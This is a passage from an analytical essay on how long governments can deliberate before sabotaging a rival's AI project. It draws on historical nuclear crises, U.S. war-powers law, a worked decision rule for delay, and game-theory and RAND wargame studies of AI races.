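Critics objected to the 24-day delay in 2015. The Bipartisan Policy Center contrasted it with the "anytime/anywhere" inspections that people had expected from the deal, and opponents warned that Iran could clean up a site in that time. Defenders answered that traces of uranium are very hard to remove. They were probably right about enrichment, but the deal also banned Iran from simulating nuclear explosions on computers. That work leaves little physical evidence, and a hidden AI project would be more like it than like enrichment.

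### Votes

American law requires less deliberation before an attack than its best-known deadlines suggest. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 (Title 50 of the U.S. Code) requires the president to consult Congress "in every possible instance" before sending forces into hostilities. This doesn't require Congress's consent, and the president decides when consultation is possible. The 48-hour deadline for reporting to Congress starts only when the forces go in.

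The 60-day limit starts later still. Under the U.S. Code, the president must stop using the forces 60 days after the report is submitted or due, whichever is earlier, unless Congress has authorised the operation or extended the period. The president can take up to 30 more days if withdrawing the troops safely requires it. These deadlines can only shorten a war that has already started, so they can't delay a strike on a data centre, which might be over in an hour.

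Congress can also vote to end an operation early. The fast-track rules give committees and both chambers a total of up to 48 days to finish work on a resolution ordering a withdrawal. In practice, the process has taken far longer. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The War Powers Resolution* (2019), the first such resolution to pass the Senate under expedited rules did so in December 2018. It concerned American support for the war in Yemen, which had begun more than three and a half years earlier.

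Most of MAIM's escalation ladder might not trigger the War Powers Resolution, because the resolution covers armed forces entering hostilities or foreign territory. Covert sabotage by an intelligence agency comes under a different law. The president must sign a finding that the action is necessary and tell the intelligence committees, but doesn't need their permission.

A vote is a deliberative brake only if the attack can't go ahead without it. The U.S. Senate's *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* would create such a brake by barring spending on a nuclear first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike. The president could act without Congress only after the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had confirmed a nuclear attack on the United States or its allies. The bill sets Congress no deadline, so lawmakers could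 stop a first strike by not voting.

The bill isn't law. Its sponsors first introduced a version in 2016 and reintroduced it in 2017, according to a January 2017 notice from the Council for a Livable World, an American arms-control group. The Senate sent the 2025 version to a committee. Even if the bill passed, it wouldn't cover cyberattacks or conventional strikes on data centres.

Congress can vote quickly when a president asks it to. In January 1991, it authorised war against Iraq four days after the first President Bush asked. In 2002, his son sent Congress a draft resolution on 19 September, and both chambers had approved the final text by 11 October. All but the fastest takeoffs would leave time for either vote.

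The greater difficulty is that Congress debates war in public, which could warn the target. In September 1964, an American official suggested hinting in a speech that the United States might attack China's nuclear facilities. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, objected that any warning could help the Chinese foil the attack. A developer that heard a legislature debating an attack on its data centres could copy its models elsewhere within hours. A closed vote in a cabinet or a small committee would avoid this, but fewer people independent of the leader proposing the attack would have a say.

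### China's bomb, 1963–64

The Johnson administration's decision on China's nuclear programme is the best-documented case of a state deliberating at length about sabotaging a rival. Burr and Richelson (2000) reconstruct it from declassified documents in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*. President Kennedy had thought a Chinese nuclear test might be the worst event of the 1960s, and he talked about sending an "anonymous airplane" to destroy the facilities before anyone had given him a thorough analysis of what a Chinese bomb would change.

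By October 1963, Robert Johnson had written a 100-page study with help from several agencies. It concluded that a Chinese bomb would not alter the balance of power in Asia for the indefinite future. Because American weapons could reach China but Chinese weapons couldn't reach the United States, China was likely to stay cautious and keep its bomb to deter attacks. Kennedy probably never saw the study.

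The Joint Chiefs of Staff meanwhile completed a plan for bombing the facilities. It required so many flights that they also proposed looking into a nuclear attack. Johnson spent the winter on a second study, about whether to attack at all, and finished it in April 1964. He found that an attack would gain perhaps four or five years. China would probably rebuild underground and might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. The United States might also have missed some of the targets. Even a successful attack might not prevent a Chinese test in the next few years, according to a declassified planning paper published by the National Security Archive.

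On 15 September 1964, President Johnson's senior advisers recommended letting China's nuclear test go ahead rather than making an unprovoked attack alone, and he agreed the same day. They still wanted to ask the Soviet Union about joint action, but the Soviet ambassador showed no interest. Johnson was campaigning as the candidate of peace in an election only weeks away, so he may have decided for reasons other than the studies.

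The advisers thought they had more time than they did. CIA analysts had reported on 26 August that China's test site could be ready within two months, but they expected no test until after the end of the year. They assumed the bomb would use plutonium and knew of only one reactor, at Baotou, that might produce it. But China was using enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou, which had been producing it since January. The test came on 16 October, 51 days after the report. A government that planned to decide by Christmas would have unknowingly set its deadline too late to act before the test.

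An independent review might have caught the mistake. Two outside nuclear advisers, Albert and Richard Latter, told the CIA that it was wrong to assume the bomb would use plutonium. Allen Whiting, a China specialist at the State Department, argued that a test was imminent. The CIA revised its estimate on 15 October, the day before the test, but still thought the test might be six to eight months away.

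The error about timing did little harm because the officials had decided they could live with a Chinese bomb. McCone (1964) notes in *Memorandum for the Record* that Secretary of State Dean Rusk told the meeting of 15 September that the exact date of the test didn't matter to him for policy. If the officials had thought a Chinese bomb intolerable, the same error would have been disastrous.

An early attack might also have hit the wrong place. Sabotaging Baotou alone, one of the options under study, would have left the enrichment plant at Lanzhou running. China's programme was real, but its consequences were milder than Kennedy had feared. China remained cautious, and Burr and Richelson think its bomb may even have hastened its reconciliation with the United States. One worry did come true when India tested a nuclear device in 1974, partly in response to China's.

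### Six days over Cuba

Kennedy's advisers told him on 16 October 1962 that the Soviet Union was building missile sites in Cuba. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Best Decision*, much of that day's discussion was about air strikes, although the defense secretary also raised the possibility of a blockade. Kennedy chose the blockade on 20 October and announced it on television two days later.

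Some of the changes in between were factual. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the head of the air force's tactical command confirmed on 21 October that a strike would reliably destroy at most 90% of the missiles. In a recorded call reproduced in the JFK Library's *Duck and Cover*, Kennedy gave his predecessor, Dwight Eisenhower, this reason for not striking. He didn't think a strike could get all the missiles, so it would have had "all of the disadvantages without finishing the job". An attack on an AI project might fail in the same way if one copy of the model survived.

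Secrecy made the six days possible. According to the JFK Library, Kennedy kept to his published schedule so the public wouldn't notice anything. The Soviet government didn't know he had found the missile sites. Once he spoke publicly, both sides bargained under much greater pressure. On 27 October, the worst day of the crisis, Soviet forces shot down an American spy plane over Cuba. The next day, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw the missiles.

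Kennedy's advisers had wanted to destroy the missiles before crews could fire them, but by 27 October the CIA judged that most of the medium-range sites were operational, so that chance had largely passed. The delay turned out to be worth more than the lost chance. The threat was real and larger than Washington knew, because Soviet forces already had nuclear warheads on the island, including short-range ones for use against an invasion. An air strike in the first days would probably have led to an invasion, and American troops would have landed within range of nuclear weapons they didn't know about.

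### Iraq, 2002–03

Inspectors returned to Iraq on 27 November 2002, after an absence of almost four years, and left on 18 March 2003 because an American-led invasion was about to begin. In those sixteen weeks, they visited more than 400 sites. The head of the IAEA told the Security Council on 7 March that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons, said he needed months more.

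American investigators concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. A few more months of inspections would have exposed the invading states to very little danger from Iraqi weapons. Much of the urgency came from their own preparations. Commanders wanted to avoid fighting in the summer heat, and they couldn't keep a large army waiting in Kuwait indefinitely.

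The inspections in Iraq produced roughly the right answer but didn't stop the invasion. The United States had never agreed to let the findings stop it, so the inspections weren't a deliberative brake in the full sense.

Congress spent about three weeks on the 2002 Iraq resolution but did no better, because lawmakers relied on the same intelligence as the president. One of its main errors was the CIA's claim that Iraq's aluminium tubes were parts for centrifuges. Specialists at the Energy Department already thought the tubes were more likely meant for rockets. Their dissent appeared in the intelligence estimate that Congress received ten days before the vote, but few members read the full document. More time would have helped only if members had used it to examine the evidence.

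### A reactor in Syria, 2007

In April 2007, Israeli officials showed the American government photographs from inside a building in eastern Syria that looked like a nuclear reactor. American analysts had high confidence that it was one, but low confidence that it belonged to a weapons programme, because they couldn't find a plant for extracting plutonium from its fuel. In July, President George W. Bush told the Israeli prime minister, Ehud Olmert, that he couldn't justify bombing it on that basis, and proposed taking the matter to the IAEA. Israel destroyed the building on 6 September.

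The two governments had a deadline, because bombing the reactor once it was running could have spread radioactive material. The CIA later said the reactor had been close to operating by August. Five months of deliberation used up most of the available time. An inspection would probably have taken too long. When the IAEA asked to see the ruins, Syria let its inspectors in only once, in June 2008, after clearing the site and putting up a new building. The agency concluded in 2011 that the destroyed building had very likely been a reactor.

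The threat was therefore real, although nobody has proved that Syria meant to build a bomb. The United States came to no harm by being cautious, partly because Israel was ready to attack on its own. Similarly, if several states fear the same AI project, a careful review by one won't stop an attack by another that decides sooner.

### Iran, June 2025

President Trump gave Iran about 60 days to reach a new nuclear agreement, with talks starting on 12 April 2025. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, which Trump called day 61. On 19 June, the White House announced that Trump would decide within two weeks whether the United States would join the attack. American bombers struck three nuclear sites on 22 June, Iranian time, less than three days after the announcement.

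The president didn't have to wait the full two weeks, and the announcement may have helped to conceal the attack. A waiting period that a leader can end at will doesn't protect against haste, and a rival that has seen one used to hide an attack is unlikely to trust the next. Congress didn't vote before the attack. On 27 June, three days after a ceasefire, the Senate voted 53 to 47 against a resolution to restrain further action.

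It is harder to say whether this threat was real. Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further. But American intelligence agencies had said in March that Iran wasn't building a weapon. Iran's intention was therefore in doubt, as a rival's probably would be in a dispute over an AI project.

The strikes left the United States knowing less about Iran's programme. An early American estimate was that they had set it back by months, and the Pentagon later estimated one to two years. Before the strikes, IAEA inspectors had been measuring Iran's uranium stock every few months. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency on 2 July, and by the end of 2025 inspectors still hadn't returned to the bombed enrichment plants or verified what had happened to the uranium. A state that sabotages an AI project might likewise lose whatever access it had,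 and then find it harder to tell whether the project had resumed.

### How far do these cases carry over?

Five cases are too few to show how long a government needs to deliberate. They are also a biased sample, since historians and journalists have written most about crises in which leaders debated an attack at length or later regretted one. Threats that intelligence agencies overlooked were never debated. Before the 1991 Gulf War, for instance, analysts thought Iraq was at least four or five years from having enough material for a bomb. Inspectors later discovered that it might have needed only 12 to 18 months. The war stopped the programme, but the governments fighting it had not known how urgent the problem was.

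A good outcome doesn't prove that the decision was good. Kennedy put the chance of war over Cuba at between one in three and even. If war had come, people might now blame his six days of deliberation for letting the missiles become operational.

None of the targets was on the way to a decisive advantage. A few Chinese bombs couldn't disarm the United States, and a Syrian reactor was years away from threatening Israel's existence. Leaders who waited too long would have faced a more dangerous opponent, but they would have kept most of their power to deter it. The cases are therefore better evidence about how long governments take, and what they get wrong when they hurry, than about the consequences of acting too late in a takeoff.

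The attackers also had less to fear in most of these cases than they would in a conflict over AI. China had no bomb yet in 1964, and Iraq, Syria and Iran had none. Cuba was the only case in which the United States faced a nuclear-armed rival, as it would if it attacked a Chinese AI project. Kennedy deliberated for six days, the shortest time in these cases apart from the 2025 decision on Iran. American spy planes had already been photographing Cuba for months, and his advisers knew how to recognise a Soviet missile site.

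## When is waiting better than striking at once?

A government has time to check a warning only if it will finish the check while an attack could still work. Even then, waiting is better only if the chance of exposing a false alarm outweighs the risk of acting too late.

### The time budget

A state that means to deliberate before it attacks has to fit four steps in before its window closes. Counting from the start of the takeoff, the condition is

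detection + assessment + decision + execution < time to the point of no return.

Deliberative brakes make both the assessment and the decision take longer. The table compares three delays from the previous section with takeoffs of different lengths: five days to get chemical weapons inspectors inside a site, 24 days to settle an access dispute under the Iran nuclear deal, and the 60-day deadline President Trump gave Iran in 2025. The comparison uses the illustrative assumptions that the first usable warning comes a third of the way into the takeoff and that sabotage remains useful until the end.

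| Length of takeoff | Days left at the warning | After a 5-day delay | After a 24-day delay | After a 60-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks | 14 | 9 | 10 days too late | 46 days too late |
| Six months | 120 | 115 | 96 | 60 |
| Eighteen months | 360 | 355 | 336 | 300 |

The days left after a delay have to cover everything else, including the attack itself. A takeoff of six months or more leaves time for any of these delays, but a three-week takeoff leaves time only for the shortest. The nine days then left for the rest of the work could be enough. Kennedy deliberated for only six days during the Cuban missile crisis, though he had clearer evidence than any government is likely to have of an intelligence recursion.

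A late warning can use up more time than a long procedure. With a lag of three and a half months, like the one for Anthropic's best model in November 2026, a state would first hear of a six-month takeoff with about 75 days left, and a 60-day delay would leave it only 15. A three-week takeoff would have ended almost three months before the warning arrived.

The last useful day may also come well before the end of the takeoff and differ for each step of the escalation ladder. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper sympathetic to deterrence, warns that better security and AI-driven surveillance could make covert sabotage increasingly infeasible. If projects also became very resistant to cyberattacks, the only remaining threat would be a missile strike, which the paper considers dangerously unstable. A state might therefore have, for example, 120 days before it lost its last option, but only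 30 to use a less dangerous one.

Execution takes time too, especially for a government that hasn't prepared. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which surveys several possible regimes for advanced AI, notes that governments are slow and may not develop the means of sabotage quickly enough. It also notes that security at the leading projects has to fall within a narrow range, strong enough to keep the technology from non-state groups but weak enough for rival states to follow each other's progress and interfere with it. A government can prepare an attack while it assesses the evidence, so the total delay can be shorter than the sum of the four times, but visible preparations may alarm the rival before the government has decided whether to strike.

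### A rule for delay

A delay can fit within the budget and still be a mistake, because the state rarely knows exactly when its window will close. The rule below is an original illustration and doesn't come from a published study. All its numbers are hypothetical. The state can attack today, or it can check first and attack later unless the check clears the project. The choice depends on six quantities:

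- *p* is the chance that the threat is real.
- *q* is the chance that the delay exposes a false alarm, if it is one.
- *C* is the expected cost of attacking, including retaliation and the risk of war.
- *h* is the chance that the window closes during the delay, if the threat is real.
- *v* is the chance that an attack works.
- *L* is the loss that a successful attack averts.

If the state attacks today, it pays *C* whether or not the threat is real, and it gains only if the threat is real and the attack works. The expected value of attacking today is

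*p*(*vL* − *C*) − (1 − *p*)*C*.

If it checks first, it keeps the chance to stop a real threat with probability 1 − *h*. Against a harmless project, it pays the cost of an attack only if the check fails to expose the mistake. The expected value of this plan is

*p*(1 − *h*)(*vL* − *C*) − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)*C*.

Subtracting the first expression from the second shows that waiting is better if

(1 − *p*)*qC* > *p* · *h* · (*vL* − *C*).

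The left side is what the state can expect to save by calling off attacks on harmless projects, and the right side is what it can expect to lose by acting too late to stop a dangerous one.

Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that the threat is real, and the delay would expose half of all false alarms. An attack would have an expected harm of 1 and an even chance of averting a loss of 10. (A one-in-ten risk of a war as bad as that loss would give an expected harm of 1.) An immediate attack has an expected value of 0.3 × 0.5 × 10 − 1, or 0.5, so the government would have a reason to attack if it couldn't wait. The left side of the rule is 0.7 × 0.5 × 1, or 0.35, and the right side is 0.3 × *h* × (0.5 × 10 − 1), or 1.2*h*. Waiting is better as long as *h* is below about 0.29.

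Even though this government thinks the attack is worthwhile, it should accept a chance of more than one in four of missing its opportunity against a real threat, because there is a 70% chance that the project is harmless.

To turn *h* into days, suppose the window is equally likely to close on any given day, as long as it is still open. If it lasts *T* days on average, the chance that it has closed after *t* days is

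*h* = 1 − *e*^(−*t*/*T*).

The government can then wait for about 0.345*T*, which is 62 days if the window lasts 180 days on average and about seven days if it averages 21. It needs the result of the check within that time. Seven days would be enough for a quick inspection, but the government might learn nothing in the first week of a 24-day dispute over access.

Quick checks tend to be less thorough. The next table therefore shows what share of false alarms a check would have to expose to justify its delay, with the other numbers unchanged.

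| Average length of the window | 5-day delay | 24-day delay | 60-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days | 36% | Never justified | Never justified |
| 180 days | 5% | 21% | 49% |
| 540 days | 2% | 7% | 18% |

If the window averages 180 days, even a rather poor five-day check is worth doing, but if it averages 21 days, no check longer than about 18 days is worthwhile, however reliable. A government facing the shorter window should focus on improving its fastest checks.

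The constant closing rate is a simplification. If the risk from a day's delay rose as progress does on the 20-month curve described earlier, an early review would add less risk than the rule suggests, and a late one would add more.

The rule also assumes that the state knows when it is too late for an attack to work, and so holds back and avoids the downsides of attacking. A state that couldn't tell would attack anyway and gain nothing. For that state, the right side of the rule becomes *p* · *h* · *vL*, and the longest worthwhile delay falls from 62 days to 48 in one case, and from seven days to between five and six in the other.

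Delay can also make the attack more dangerous. While a government deliberates, its rival might fix the weakness that made covert sabotage possible, leaving only options that escalate the conflict further. In the example, waiting is a mistake if it raises the harm from a later attack by more than about 54%, even if an attack is certain to remain possible. A government could miss this if it focused on when it would run out of options.

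### An attack that probably won't work

The case for haste depends heavily on how likely the attack is to succeed. If *v* is 0.2 instead of 0.5, *vL* − *C* falls from 4 to 1, and the right side of the rule can't exceed 0.3, which is less than the 0.35 on the left. Waiting is then better than attacking at once, even if the window is certain to close during the wait.

An attack isn't justified either now or after waiting. An attack today would have an expected benefit of 0.3 × 0.2 × 10, or 0.6, at a cost of 1. If the state checks and finds no innocent explanation, the chance that the threat is real rises from 30% to about 46%, because the check would have cleared half of the harmless projects. The expected benefit of an attack is then about 0.92, which is still less than its cost.

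When *v* is between about 0.22 and 0.33, the check can change the decision in the other direction. An immediate attack isn't worthwhile, but an attack becomes worthwhile if the check fails to clear the project and the window is still open. The check might therefore give a hesitant government the confidence to attack.

Sabotage that merely delayed the rival would avert only part of the loss, so planners should lower *L* as well as *v* when they assess a temporary measure. The government needs to know how much of the danger would remain after the operation, as well as the commander's estimate of its chance of hitting the target.

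### When everything is at stake

People who argue for haste often treat the loss from a rival's victory (*L*) as almost unlimited. In the rule, this loss matters only relative to the cost of attacking (*C*), and a very high ratio leaves almost no time to deliberate. The table varies *L*/*C* and keeps the other numbers from the example.

| Loss averted, relative to the cost of attacking | Longest worthwhile delay if the window averages 180 days | If it averages 21 days |
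|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 62 days | 7 days |
| 20 times | 25 days | 3 days |
| 100 times | 4 days | 12 hours |
| 1,000 times | 10 hours | 1 hour |

In the last row, the loss is 1,000 times the cost of attacking, so an immediate attack is worthwhile whenever the threat has more than a one-in-500 chance of being real. A government that believed this would, absurdly, have to attack almost every large AI project it couldn't inspect. Its rivals could use the same reasoning to attack its own projects.

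A government that expects a vast loss from a rival's domination should not treat the harm from attacking as small and fixed. An attack on a nuclear-armed state carries some risk of nuclear war, and a government that considers domination almost infinitely bad may think much the same of a war that destroys its cities. If the expected harm from attacking were a tenth of the loss from domination, the government would again have 62 days in the slower case. If it were half, an attack with an even chance of working would gain nothing, even if the threat were certainly real.

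Plausible beliefs about how bad each catastrophe would be can therefore lead to anything from attacking within hours to never attacking. It is hard to estimate how much worse one would be than the other, since nobody has lived through either. Officials who agree on all the intelligence could still disagree about this comparison and want opposite things. In a crisis, it would help to know whether they were disagreeing about the evidence or about the comparison.

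A government can also try to reduce the loss from a rival's breakthrough, which Frelinger and Mueller would do by building resilience. If *L* fell from 10 to 5 in the example, an immediate attack would no longer be worthwhile, and the government could use the whole delay to find out more.

### A demand that alerts the rival

Unlike a secret review, an inspection demand shows the rival that someone is suspicious. A rival with something to hide could then copy its models elsewhere, strengthen its defences or speed up. The demand might therefore lower *v* and raise *h* in the rule.

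Even a small loss of surprise greatly shortens the longest worthwhile delay. If a demand lowered the chance of a successful attack from 0.5 to 0.4, that delay would fall from 62 days to about ten in the slower case, and from a week to about a day in the faster one. If the demand lowered the chance below about 0.38, attacking at once would be better, even if the window stayed open.

On the other hand, an inspection should expose more false alarms than a secret review. If inspectors caught 90% of them instead of half, a delay of up to 82 days would be worthwhile in the slower case, even with the chance of success at 0.4. This assumes the rival lets the inspectors in and they know what to look for. Demanding an inspection that the rival is almost certain to refuse would give up surprise and might gain little information.

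The rival might also speed up. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* points out that a state that reaches superintelligence before an attack could then block it. The threat of sabotage therefore gives the rival a reason to hurry. If a demand led the rival to race, halving the average time left from 180 days to 90, the longest worthwhile delay would also halve, to 31 days. The government couldn't work out this limit from a forecast of technical progress alone, because it would depend partly on how the rival responded to the demand.

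The rule leaves out the best possible result of a demand, which is that the rival stops a dangerous project. Supporters of MAIM are counting on this. IAPS lays out their argument as a chain of claims, the last of which is that the United States would back down rather than risk a third world war. Suppose a rival with a dangerous project has a one-in-ten chance of abandoning it during the delay, which would spare the state the whole loss. With the original numbers, the longest worthwhile delay nearly doubles, to about 121 days in the slower case and 14 in the faster one. A government that was confident of this result could justify waiting much longer than one that saw the demand only as a way to gather evidence.

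This makes inspections more attractive early on, before the rival has much to lose by delay or much to gain by rushing. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a similar conclusion about monitoring in general. Reliable evidence that a rival is far from AGI removes the immediate pressure to hurry, so the leader can spend more time on safety. Evidence that the rival is close could instead lead the side that is behind to deploy an unsafe system to avoid losing, which Tan calls a "breakout" instability. A frightened government might resort to sabotage for the same reason.

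### Why a shared disaster might not slow a race

Tan's paper, first posted in December 2025, is mainly about a different decision. Two states are racing to build AGI, and each must decide when to deploy it. With probability π the system is safe, and the state that deployed it gains its value, *V*. Otherwise, both states suffer a catastrophe of cost *D*. Deployment also costs *I*. If the loser gains nothing when the system is safe, the payoffs are

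deploying first: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

coming second: −(1 − π)*D*.

The catastrophe harms both sides equally, so it cancels out when a state compares the two. Deploying first is therefore better whenever π*V* is greater than *I*, however large *D* is.

With hypothetical values of π = 0.5, *D* = 10 and *I* = 1, a state would rather deploy than come second if AGI is worth more than 2, but deploying has a negative expected payoff until AGI is worth 12. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If the catastrophe were ten times as bad (*D* = 100), the lower limit would stay at 2 but the upper limit would rise to 102, so states would deploy at an expected loss over a wider range of values.

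This reasoning depends on the rival deploying if the state doesn't. If AGI is worth 6 in the example, deploying first gives an expected payoff of −3 and coming second gives −5, but both sides would get 0 if neither deployed. Tan defends leaving out the case where neither deploys by arguing that the race has already started and the opponent will accelerate by default. That is reasonable if neither state can influence or stop the other, but a state considering sabotage thinks it can stop its rival.

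When sabotage is an option, the harm from a catastrophe no longer cancels out of the state's decision. A successful attack could prevent the rival's accident, so a worse possible accident makes attacking more attractive. The harm from a war also affects the decision, because the state can avoid that war by not attacking. Tan finds the same in a nuclear standoff, where a more harmful war makes a first strike less attractive because a state that holds back survives. A Lowy Institute commentary on the suicide region concludes that for states in the race, "the rational move is to ignore the risk", but that advice would be wrong for sabotage, whatever its merits for deploying AGI.

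Tan's model also doesn't show how long a state should spend checking on its rival. Time matters in the model because more safety research raises the chance that a system will be safe, but nobody uses that time to find out whether a reported threat is real. Tan calculates the thresholds by comparing payoffs at the moment of deployment, and leaves it to future research to value the option to wait.

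Tan proposes reducing the pressure by sharing AGI's value. In the example, guaranteeing the loser about 45% of that value would remove the incentive to deploy before doing so was in the two states' joint interest. A similar guarantee would reduce the loss a saboteur hoped to avert, but it would also run into the commitment problem described earlier.

### Games about racing, pausing and sabotage

RAND has published models that give states other choices. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a baseline programme and a faster one that gives less priority to reducing risk. In the basic game, they choose at the same time, and exactly one of them is certain to develop AGI. They are more likely to accelerate if the advantage of being first is greater than the perceived risks. If the perceived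 risks are larger, they may still race, but cooperation becomes more stable.

Neither country can attack the other in this game. Both have the same information and the same view of the benefits and risks, so an independent review would have no disputed warning to correct. A second version lets strategies change over time, which is useful for studying a race, but deliberation can only help a country avoid a false alarm if it has some doubt about its rival.

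*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a single encounter between the United States and China in which each can sabotage the other. Mutual cooperation would give the highest economic growth, but each country has an incentive to sabotage, and in equilibrium both do. Root then adds repeated play, preemptive strikes and "wonder weapons" made possible by AGI. Each addition strengthens the incentives to compete and makes the relationship less stable.

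The result for repeated play is a little surprising, because rivals who expect to deal with each other again often have a reason to cooperate. Perhaps a country that expects a decisive victory cares less about future dealings. Root finds more room for cooperation after adding cumulative dangers, such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation, which could give both countries a reason to support nonproliferation.

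Root's summary doesn't mention a choice between acting now and checking first. Repeated play lets a country respond to what its rival did in an earlier round, and the country may learn something from that, but this is different from delaying a strike to verify a warning when the time to act is running out. A model of deliberation would need to include both the chance that checking corrects a mistake and the chance that the delay makes action impossible.

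Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) reach a more hopeful result in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, where two states can race towards superintelligence or pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of experts. In their model, the harm from losing control can be much larger than the benefit of winning safely. If it is large enough relative to that benefit, each state does better by pausing.

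At lower costs, the outcome depends partly on how far apart the states are. If they are nearly level, they are most tempted to cut corners, and both may race. If one is well ahead, it may pause while the other races to overtake it. In a third situation, both would prefer to pause together, but each fears that the other will cheat. A pause is more likely to be rational when the states are moderately uncertain whether superintelligence is achievable, because neither can be confident that racing would succeed.

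Roussel and colleagues differ from Tan because they assume states can reduce the danger by pausing, while Tan assumes the second mover remains exposed to the same catastrophe whatever it does. Whether pausing reduces the danger matters more than the size of the disaster. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, also argue that mutual restraint is rational for each country. A government that accepted their view would have more reason to spend time on an inspection or an agreement, since the rival might have its own reasons to stop, whereas one that accepted Tan's would expect the rival to use the time to get ahead.

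During a moratorium, however, neither side builds superintelligence, whereas the suspected project may continue at full speed while a state delays an attack. Roussel and colleagues help to explain why a state might accept a moratorium, but their model doesn't show how many days a state can safely wait before attacking.

### What happened when players thought time was short

Exercises with people can show how officials might react to believing they have little time, which these models leave out. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report six runs of a RAND exercise called Two Moonshots. The players discussed what to recommend to the American president, with someone playing the national security adviser. They first learned from intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided on a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second turn,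 a leading American company announced that it had crossed a threshold it considered AGI and asked for government support.

The players' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on what they meant by AGI. Those who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual processes. Players who worried more about safety were willing to give up some advantage over China to reach an understanding with it.

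This is some evidence that belief in a closing window can weaken checks on hasty action before anyone has established how long the window is. The players had to judge technical claims from both China and the company, and they wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether AGI would give its owner a lasting advantage. In the delay rule's terms, they were uncertain about *L* and *h* as well as *p*. A player who assumed all three were high would naturally see procedure as an obstacle.

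The exercise can't show whether the aggressive players were right. It was about responding to AGI in general, so their aggression doesn't necessarily mean they favored sabotage. It was also run only six times, and people may be bolder when a mistake won't start a war.

The two-hour format of RAND's AGI crisis exercises limited what players could learn about delay. Rich Girven of RAND reports that its teams had run 52 sessions across nine scenarios, for a total of more than 1,400 player hours. He says the Two Moonshots sessions showed a need for credible technical verification and for the ability to act quickly. Those needs can conflict when verification takes weeks, and players experience little of that conflict in a two-hour discussion.

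A closer test would let players order a review or demand an inspection, which would use up days in the game while the rival could still act. Some runs would contain a harmless project and others a real threat, and the players wouldn't know which. The organisers could then count how many mistaken attacks the delay prevented and how many real threats it allowed to succeed, and compare those results across fast and slow takeoffs.

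## Could limited sabotage buy time for a decision?

A government worried about a rival's project might be able to interfere just enough to slow it down, and deliberate in the meantime, instead of attacking at once or waiting for more evidence. If the project turned out to be harmless, the rival would have lost some days of work but kept its data centres. This helps only if the interference slows the rival and the rival's response doesn't leave the government with less time than it had before.

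### The case for small steps

Hendrycks and Khoja want states to start with limited acts of sabotage, mainly to influence the rival rather than to gain time to deliberate. If talks have failed to settle what is acceptable, they argue, a state can use an early act of sabotage to show the rival that it has crossed a line. They also expect the threat of further sabotage to slow the rival, since the money and effort it spends on defence can't go into research.

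Oscar Delaney argues in a paper for IAPS that China would probably begin with cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage, which would give the two governments time to negotiate before an all-out war.

A defender of MAIM suggested in the comments on Wildeford and Delaney's essay that stealing a rival's model weights could count as a kind of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two states without destroying anything. The theft wouldn't slow the leader's own progress, but the leader would need longer to get far enough ahead to dominate. The thief would still need enough chips to run the stolen model on a large scale, and Delaney points out that China might not have them.

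### How much time would the rival lose?

In his essay for MIRI, David Abecassis argues that sabotage would delay a rival's AI project but would not prevent the rival from reaching its goal. Developers track a model's performance closely during its main training, so they would probably notice interference before it finished. They could then restore a version saved before the damage. If that version were three days old, they would lose about three days of work, plus the time it took to find out what had gone wrong.

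Hardware damage would take longer to repair, but it is hard to damage enough of the hardware. Abecassis compares this with Stuxnet, the malware that wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant. He counts that attack as a success, but it probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI chips may be of several types, housed in several places and run by several operators. Staff who noticed an attack spreading could turn off the power.

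If a partial disruption cuts a project's pace by a fixed share *s* for *D* days, the project falls *s* × *D* days behind. This holds even if progress is accelerating, because the project reaches every later stage that many days late. The table applies the formula to three hypothetical disruptions, one using the Stuxnet figure.

| Reduction in pace | If it lasts a week | If it lasts 30 days | If it lasts 180 days |
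|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | Less than a day | 3 days | 20 days |
| 50% | 3½ days | 15 days | 90 days |
| 100% | 7 days | 30 days | 180 days |

Losing 11% of its chips might slow a company by less than 11%, since it could drop its least useful experiments first. But a company that suspected tampering might have to stop and check systems that were undamaged. Delaney notes that China could merely claim to have planted malicious code in an American model, which might make the United States hesitate to use that model for military purposes.

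Hendrycks and Khoja are more optimistic about sabotage. They point out that leading AI projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, that security at most companies is lax, and that a powerful state could block the supply of advanced AI hardware "for months or years". But a year-long blockade might delay a project by less than a year, because the company can keep using the chips it already has. In a takeoff driven by better software, those chips might be enough.

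*Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, predicts that deterrence would slow AI progress but not stop it for good, because researchers can keep improving algorithms and hardware without huge clusters in known locations. The paper also notes that cyberattacks have rarely had very large effects, even in wars involving states with leading cyber forces.

Delaney has come closest to quantifying the delay. He thinks there is a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it. If China did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it would carry out attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months. Together these imply a 42% chance of such a delay. His headline figure is lower, about 25%, because it also requires the United States to back down. These estimates are personal judgements and cover attacks of every size, up to nuclear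 detonations, so we can infer little from them about what small, reversible steps could achieve.

### What happened in games

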